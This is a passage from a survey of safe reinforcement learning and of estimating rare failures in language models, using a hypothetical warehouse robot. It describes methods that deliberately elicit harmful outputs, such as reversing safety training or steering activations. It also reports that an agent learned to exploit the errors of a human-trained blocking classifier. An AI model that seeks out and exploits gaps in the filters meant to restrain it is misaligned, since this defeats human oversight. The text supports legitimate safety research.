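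The designer would have to reweight the rewards too, or the robot would learn to drive as though the aisle were blocked half the time. The dangerous situations also change as the policy improves, so an old guess about them gradually becomes less useful. At the tolerated rate, these 500 updates would include about 5,000 catastrophes, so the method can only be used in simulators.

In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) use a second policy to get extra failures. They use "safety paradox" to mean that a safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, which makes its estimates of danger worse and so undermines its safety. They prove that an upper bound on the estimation error grows as the policy becomes safer. This doesn't prove that the error itself grows, but their experiments suggest it does.

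Feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI) trains one policy to do the task safely and a dual policy to break the safety constraint. Whenever more than 95% of recent states appear to be safe, the dual policy collects half of the data. A limit on the KL divergence between the two policies keeps them similar, so that the dual policy's violations resemble ones the main policy might commit. In one driving task, the main policy goes around the hazards while the dual policy drives through them.

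FDPI uses importance sampling to correct for the dual policy's share of the data. The correct weight for a state depends on every path that leads to it, but FDPI approximates it from the one path the agent took, by multiplying the ratios of the two policies' action probabilities along that path. Such products quickly become extreme. FDPI limits the KL divergence to 5, compared with 0.01 for a CPO update. If the two policies differed by the full amount at every step, typical weights would be about e⁻⁵⁰ after ten steps. The dual policy's later data would then have almost no effect, so the correction only works if the policies stay much closer than the limit requires.

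Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Averaged over the tasks, it had the lowest cost of the methods compared and nearly the highest return. The most informative comparison is with the same algorithm without the dual policy. That version collected about a tenth as many examples of violations in most tasks. When a simple robot had to reach goals, adding the dual policy reduced unsafe steps per episode from 0.61 to 0.09, with almost the same return. When the robot had to push a box, unsafe steps fell from 0.78 to 0.44, but the runs varied so much that this could be chance.

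CPO had 0.90 unsafe steps per episode on the goal task and earned 6% of FDPI's return. That comparison is less fair because training lasted only 2 million steps, and CPO uses each batch once while FDPI reuses stored data.

Even 0.09 unsafe steps per episode is 900 times the warehouse limit. The dual policy should still help with CPO's main difficulty, since its violations would give the cost network examples of dangerous driving. But it only produces accidents that worse driving can cause. If a good driver has an accident only when a pallet falls at the wrong moment, finding that accident in fewer trials requires making the pallet fall more often, which is the kind of change APE makes. Yang and colleagues also intend their method only for simulators, where extra violations do no harm.

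### Rare failures of language models

A language model that answers millions of requests a day can fail daily even if it passed every test before its release. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate measured in testing by the expected number of requests, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 gives 100 expected failures in a million requests. This method predicts zero failures for any number of requests if the tests found none.

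In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from such a test by measuring each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be one in a million for a request that the model has refused every time. They found that the highest elicitation probability tends to rise in a regular way as the number of requests increases.

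Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n, −ln Q(n) falls by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. If −ln Q(n) is 16 at n = 100 and 12 at n = 1,000, the factor is 0.75, so the forecast is 9 at n = 10,000 and 6.75 at n = 100,000. The riskiest request would then have an elicitation probability of about 6 in a million in a test of 1,000 requests, and about 1 in 1,000 in a deployment of 100,000. In practice, they fit this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

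The main experiments tested four Anthropic models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

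Most of these results are based on the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to measure. A smaller test used complete answers and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword for the substance. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the test excluded substances for which the model already gave harmful answers easily.

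Jones and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their forecasts rely on ten data points, so the results are sensitive to which requests are in the test. The largest extrapolation they checked was three orders of magnitude. They believe the method would extend to billions of requests, but checking this would have been too expensive. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model.

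Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling. It suits language models well because a developer can calculate the exact probability of any answer under both the real model and a modified one, without having to estimate how often outside events happen, such as a person stepping into an aisle.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by adding a vector to its internal activations. They then reweight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. They also showed that testing a single answer per request can be misleading, because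 Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, obtain the unsafe version by reversing the model's safety training. They compare the probabilities of each next word-piece before and after that training, then shift them back past their original values until failures become common. In their main example, a model that should write secure code failed in 124 of 1,024 answers at the chosen shift. ALE also uses these failures to estimate how fast the failure rate changes with the size of the shift, so it can estimate the real model's rate by extending a straight line in the logarithm of the rate back to that model.

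Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct test results. ALE could measure rates down to about 1 in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 labelled answers. But the line is long, so the estimate is sensitive to errors in its slope. If the real rate in the main example were 1 in 100,000, a 10% error in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of about 2.6.

Reichherzer and colleagues also tried ordinary reweighting on the same answers. It was more accurate for short expressions, which could fail in only one way. For longer functions that could fail in several ways, its estimates were sometimes far off, because the unsafe version didn't always fail in all of those ways. This is the same problem as the warehouse robot's shelf problem, except that here every probability is known exactly.

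In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without building an unsafe version. Their method regularly shifts sampling effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure. It needs a signal to identify those answers, and it takes this signal from the model's internal activations.

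These estimates become harder to check as the failures become rarer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates of probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which are impractical to measure by direct sampling. Even an accurate estimate applies only to the requests it was made for. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

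## Preventing failures that training has not yet seen

Importance sampling and adversarial training still need failures to happen, which is acceptable only in a simulator. To learn on the real floor, the warehouse robot has to avoid catastrophes it has never had. Its own data can't show what would cause them, so the designer has to rely on an assumption instead.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as dangerous

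From a batch without catastrophes, CPO's cost network learns to predict almost no danger anywhere. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a network, the critic, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe after each action in each state, and they deliberately bias its estimates upwards.

The training objective has two parts. One fits the critic to recorded outcomes, as usual. The other raises the critic's estimate of danger for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the stored data. So if the policy starts to favour an action it has rarely tried, the critic will tend to overestimate that action's danger.

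The critic also filters actions while the robot collects data. The policy draws an action, and if the critic's estimate for that action is above a threshold, the policy draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimate. The policy updates resemble CPO's and use the same step size of 0.01, but they also use the inflated cost advantages and an adjustable cost weight.

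Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with four training runs each. A point robot and a car each had to cross a maze with traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. They report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. CPO also got close to zero failures eventually, but much later than the new method.

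The limit in the main comparison was 0.03 failures per episode, 300 times the warehouse tolerance. Even with a limit of 0, agents failed quite a few times early in training, which the researchers attribute mainly to errors in the untrained critic. They say that an agent that learns only from its own experience has to fail a few times.

Labelled examples can replace some of these failures. In one test, the researchers gave each method 1,000 samples from the car task, labelled by whether the car was inside a trap. Failures fell for every method, most clearly for the researchers' own. But whoever labels the samples has to know where the traps are.

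The theory gives little extra assurance. The bound on the risk after an update is CPO's bound plus a term for sampling error, minus a term for the critic's overestimate. At the settings in the paper, with γ = 0.99 and a worst-case ε_C of 2, the cost advantages would have to be overestimated by more than 28 on average to cancel the excess that CPO permits, but a cost advantage is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't be wrong by more than 2.

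In the warehouse, the filter's threshold would be

(1 − γ) × (d − failure rate in the last batch)

After a batch without catastrophes, this limit is 0.005 × 0.0001, or one in two million, and a network's estimates of danger are likely to be far less precise than that. After a batch with one catastrophe, the limit is negative, so no action can pass and the robot always takes the least dangerous of the 100 actions it draws.

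The critic can still help before the first catastrophe by discouraging sudden changes in behaviour, but it does not detect dangerous habits the robot already has. If the robot has taken a blind corner too fast 1,000 times without meeting anyone, the stored data contain that action and no bad outcome. The policy's choices there match the stored ones, so the raising and lowering of the critic's estimate roughly cancel, and the estimate stays near zero.

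### Staying safe under every plausible model

A robot can learn its stopping distance from ordinary driving, without hitting anyone. It can then use a model of its own motion to calculate that a certain speed near a corner would be fatal. Model-based safe exploration uses such predictions to avoid failures. Because every ordinary episode improves the model, this approach suits rare catastrophes better than methods that learn about danger only from constraint violations.

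ActSafe is an algorithm of this kind, which As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, designed to keep the cost return within its limit in every training episode. It starts with policies that the designer already knows to be safe and then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a model of how the state changes after each action, with an error range around every prediction.
2. Treat every model within those ranges as plausible, and accept a policy only if its expected cost meets the limit under the worst of them.
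3. Among the accepted policies, run the one that visits the states where the model is least certain.
4. Add the new data, which narrows the error ranges and lets more policies qualify.

After a set number of episodes, ActSafe stops exploring for its own sake and looks for reward among the accepted policies.

The error ranges can only shrink around untried actions if the world is smooth, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Suppose the warehouse robot needs 0.40 metres to stop from a speed of 1 metre per second, and the designer assumes that each extra metre per second adds at most 0.60 metres. At 1.1 metres per second, the robot must then be able to stop within

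0.40 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.46 metres

If the robot has 0.50 metres to spare, it can safely try any speed up to about 1.17 metres per second. A measurement at that speed will probably show a shorter stopping distance than the worst case, which makes a slightly higher speed safe to try. The robot can keep raising its speed this way without ever failing to stop in time.

Suppose that above 1.12 metres per second the wheels lose their grip on a polished stretch of floor, and the stopping distance jumps to 2 metres. The calculation still puts it below 0.50 metres. No measurement at lower speeds reveals the jump, so the first evidence of it is the robot's failure to stop in time. A larger allowance for change would make the method more cautious, but no finite allowance can account for a true jump.

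ActSafe's smoothness assumption has two parts. The dynamics and the cost must not change faster than a set maximum rate, and the dynamics must belong to a class of smooth functions with a known bound on their complexity. The method also assumes that the cost function is known and that random disturbances follow a bell curve of constant width. If all of this holds, then with a chosen probability, such as 95%, every policy that ActSafe runs during training is safe.

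The warehouse breaks these assumptions in several places. A catastrophe cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment of contact, so it has no maximum rate of change. The designer could replace it with a graded cost based on distance and speed, but that would bring back the problems of warning signs. People are harder to fit to the assumptions, because a worker who steps out from behind a shelf in one episode out of 100 is nothing like a small, normally distributed disturbance to a smooth motion.

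In the experiments closest to the theory, ActSafe learned to control a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. The pendulum had to avoid swinging too fast, and the cart had to stay near the centre. ActSafe incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on its average model did. ActSafe's caution reduced its final reward. The ten episodes show that the error ranges matter, but they are too few to establish anything about a failure rate of one in 10,000.

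For robots that learn from camera images, the researchers replaced the statistical model with several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The weight given to this disagreement has to be tuned, so the guarantee no longer applies. This version broke the cost limit much less than CPO and other methods on Safety Gym tasks. But it first needed a warm-up of 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour, which would be 200 episodes of driving in the warehouse.

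### Checking a sample of the plausible models

Finding the worst of infinitely many plausible models is generally intractable, so ActSafe's practical versions approximate it. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a finite number of models at random and require the policy to meet a slightly tightened limit under each. As data come in, the algorithm clips the sampled models to the current error ranges.

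They also changed how the algorithm explores. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that visit enough uncertain states. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet this condition, because little is left to learn safely.

The safety proof holds only if at least one sampled model is close to the truth. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of being close enough, about 3 million samples give a 95% chance that at least one is, by the same arithmetic as the 3/ε rule for testing. The paper's bound on the number of samples can be far higher. With four state variables and a complexity bound of 3, it is about 200 million, before accounting for how close the best model has to be.

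Closeness is an even bigger obstacle in the warehouse. The proof tightens the limit by

ζ√n × T² / σ

where ζ is the largest error of the closest model, n the number of state variables, T the episode length and σ the size of the random disturbances. (The maximum cost per step is 1 here.) The tightening has to stay below the limit of 0.0001, or no policy can qualify. With n = 4 and T = 1,000, the closest model would have to match reality to within a twenty-billionth of σ. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on the number of models can be large, and report that far fewer were enough in practice.

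On the pendulum and cart tasks, their method met the limit in every episode of five training runs and came close to the best possible reward. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to drive around a pile of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The algorithm first trained on recorded drives of the car, which gave it an initial policy and a calibrated set of neural networks. It then learned online, and over three runs it improved the reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A version that used only the average of its networks' cost predictions had higher costs.

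Three runs on one obstacle are a small test, but they show that a robot can learn on hardware while keeping a graded cost within a limit. The researchers list two restrictions that would also affect the warehouse. The method limits only the expected cost, and someone has to reset the car after each episode.

Adding more models doesn't help if they all leave out the same danger. If the recorded drives took place on a dry floor, the networks may all agree on a stopping distance that is wrong on a wet one. Because their disagreement is small, it gives no warning of the error.

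### Testing each change on chosen scenarios

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) applies the smoothness assumption to the policy's parameters instead of the robot's surroundings. Its method, SCPO, begins with a safe but slow backup controller. A neural network adds a correction to the controller's actions. The correction is zero at first, so the combined policy starts out exactly as safe as the backup.

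At each update, SCPO computes the parameter change that would most improve performance on the task. It then runs the changed policy on a set of test scenarios and measures safety in each, for instance by the smallest distance to an obstacle. Finally, it combines this change with other recent ones, choosing the combination closest to the original change that should keep every measurement within its limit.

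In the simplest case, SCPO has tried only one change. Say the current policy keeps 0.10 metres more clearance than it needs, and the full change would leave it 0.05 metres short. A straight line between these two results suggests that 67% of the change is safe. SCPO allows for curvature as well. If the change has length 1 and the smoothness constant is 0.1, the permitted share x must satisfy

−0.10 + 0.15x + 0.05(x² + x) ≤ 0

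which gives about 45%. SCPO tests the resulting policy on the scenarios again. If it fails, the algorithm raises the smoothness constant, which shortens the step, and repeats the calculation.

Clearance shrinks before a collision, so SCPO can detect growing danger without any collisions having occurred, which is an advantage over CPO with a binary cost. SCPO also doesn't need a gradient of the safety measure, only its value in each test.

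The claim that every policy stays safe "on all considered rollouts" covers only a set of safety-critical scenarios that somebody has chosen, which Cao and colleagues describe as a practical substitute for checking everything. If no scenario has a worker kneeling behind a pallet, SCPO can make the robot more dangerous to kneeling workers at every update even though all the tests pass.

One rollout per scenario isn't enough when outcomes depend on chance. The paper assumes a deterministic system, in which the same policy always does the same thing from the same start. If a worker steps out at a random moment, and only 1% of those moments lead to a collision, a single rollout will miss the collision 99% of the time. The final test also needs scenarios that were not used in training.

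The evidence so far comes from two small experiments. In one, a network had to fit a wavy curve without exceeding a maximum height, a limit SCPO checked at 64 points. In the other, a controller for an object moving along a line had to imitate a deliberately harmful expert. The controller moved towards the expert's behaviour but kept the backup's ability to bring the object to rest from a wide range of starting states. The researchers consider SCPO's caution its main limitation, because SCPO can restrict a harmful step but can't provide a better direction.

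### Blocking dangerous actions

A shield changes a policy's actions just before the robot carries them out, without changing the policy itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a shield that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. An action is safe in a given state if taking it leaves the robot able to stay within its constraints forever.

For example, the robot is 1 metre from the end of a shelf where a person could appear, and it can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It can stop within that metre from a speed of at most

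√(2 × 2 × 1) = 2 metres per second

If the policy outputs 2.6, the shield reduces it to 2. The shield also blocks the dangerous actions that a Gaussian policy occasionally samples. It works from the first episode and needs no record of accidents.

But the shield's model has to be right. If the floor is wet and the robot can only brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 4 metres to stop from the speed the shield allowed. Training can make such an error worse, because when speed earns reward and the shield appears to handle the danger, the policy learns to drive as fast as the shield allows. A cautious designer would therefore assume weak brakes, even though the robot would then make fewer deliveries.

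Filters of this kind can also lead to arbitrarily poor exploration, according to As and colleagues, so the robot may never find a good policy. Cao and colleagues point out that the network typically gets no information about the filter, so a policy trained with the filter may be dangerous without it.

Without a reliable model, the shield has to learn which actions to block. The simplest version keeps a list of every action that has caused a catastrophe, along with the state it happened in. Each mistake must therefore happen once before the shield can block it, so if there are 40 distinct ways to run somebody over, completing the list takes 40 accidents. Real sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so a useful shield also has to recognise situations similar to those on its list, which again requires the smoothness assumption.

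*Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) trains a neural network to do this. For each Safety Gym task, the network was trained on 100,000 state-action pairs, about half of them unsafe, from a robot moving at random. PPO with the learned filter had the fewest violations of the methods compared, somewhat fewer even than the Lagrangian methods. The filter also lowered the reward, in some cases by a lot.

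Collecting some 50,000 unsafe examples is practical only in a simulator. The filter also treats an action as safe if it doesn't immediately cause a violation, so a loaded robot could speed up on a wet floor until it can no longer stop. The model-based shield rules out such actions, provided its model includes the wet floor.

### Learning from a human overseer

People can recognise many dangers without first causing an accident. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a learning agent and block each catastrophic action before it took effect. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking for the rest of the agent's training.

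The scheme was tested on three Atari games, with about four hours of human oversight. In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it meant shooting one's own defensive barriers. These catastrophes are easy to recognise, and the scheme prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. In Road Runner, a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, which can happen in more ways. The scheme reduced these catastrophes but did not eliminate them, because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged.

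This failure could happen with any learned filter. An agent that earns reward from a dangerous action will keep using any filter error that lets the action through. The filter therefore has to be accurate on the unusual cases that the agent seeks out, and a test on typical cases doesn't measure that accuracy.

Labour is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their scheme would need an infeasible amount of it in more complex environments. If the warehouse robot attempts a catastrophic action in one episode out of 10,000, an overseer will watch for 278 hours, on average, to see one example. Collecting 1,000 examples would take about 140 working years. A clumsier robot would provide examples sooner, but the overseer would have to be more reliable. If the robot attempts a catastrophic action in 1% of episodes, the overseer has to stop 99 out of 100 attempts to meet the tolerance.

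The overseer also has to act in time. A game can run slowly or pause, but a heavy robot needs distance to stop. In the warehouse, the overseer would have to intervene when the robot enters the aisle too fast, before anyone is visibly in danger. That requires good judgement about what might happen next, and many of these interventions would prove unnecessary.

### What the designer has to know beforehand

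The table lists the knowledge each method requires before training on the real floor begins, and an accident the method could fail to prevent if that knowledge is incomplete.

| Method | Knowledge needed beforehand | Accident it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative safety critic | Some examples of failures, recorded or labelled by hand | The robot takes a blind corner too fast, as it has often done without harm |
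| ActSafe and sampled models | A bound on how abruptly the surroundings can change, a known cost and a safe first policy | The wheels suddenly lose their grip above a certain speed |
| Parameter-space projection | A safe backup controller and a list of dangerous scenarios | A worker kneels behind a pallet, which is not on the list |
| Shield from a known model | An accurate model of the robot and its surroundings | The brakes are weaker on a wet floor than in the model |
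| Shield learned from mistakes | Examples of each kind of mistake, usually from a simulator | A shelf falls on someone, which never happened in the simulator |
| Human intervention | An overseer who recognises danger in time, and enough hours of oversight | The classifier fails to recognise an unusual situation after taking over |
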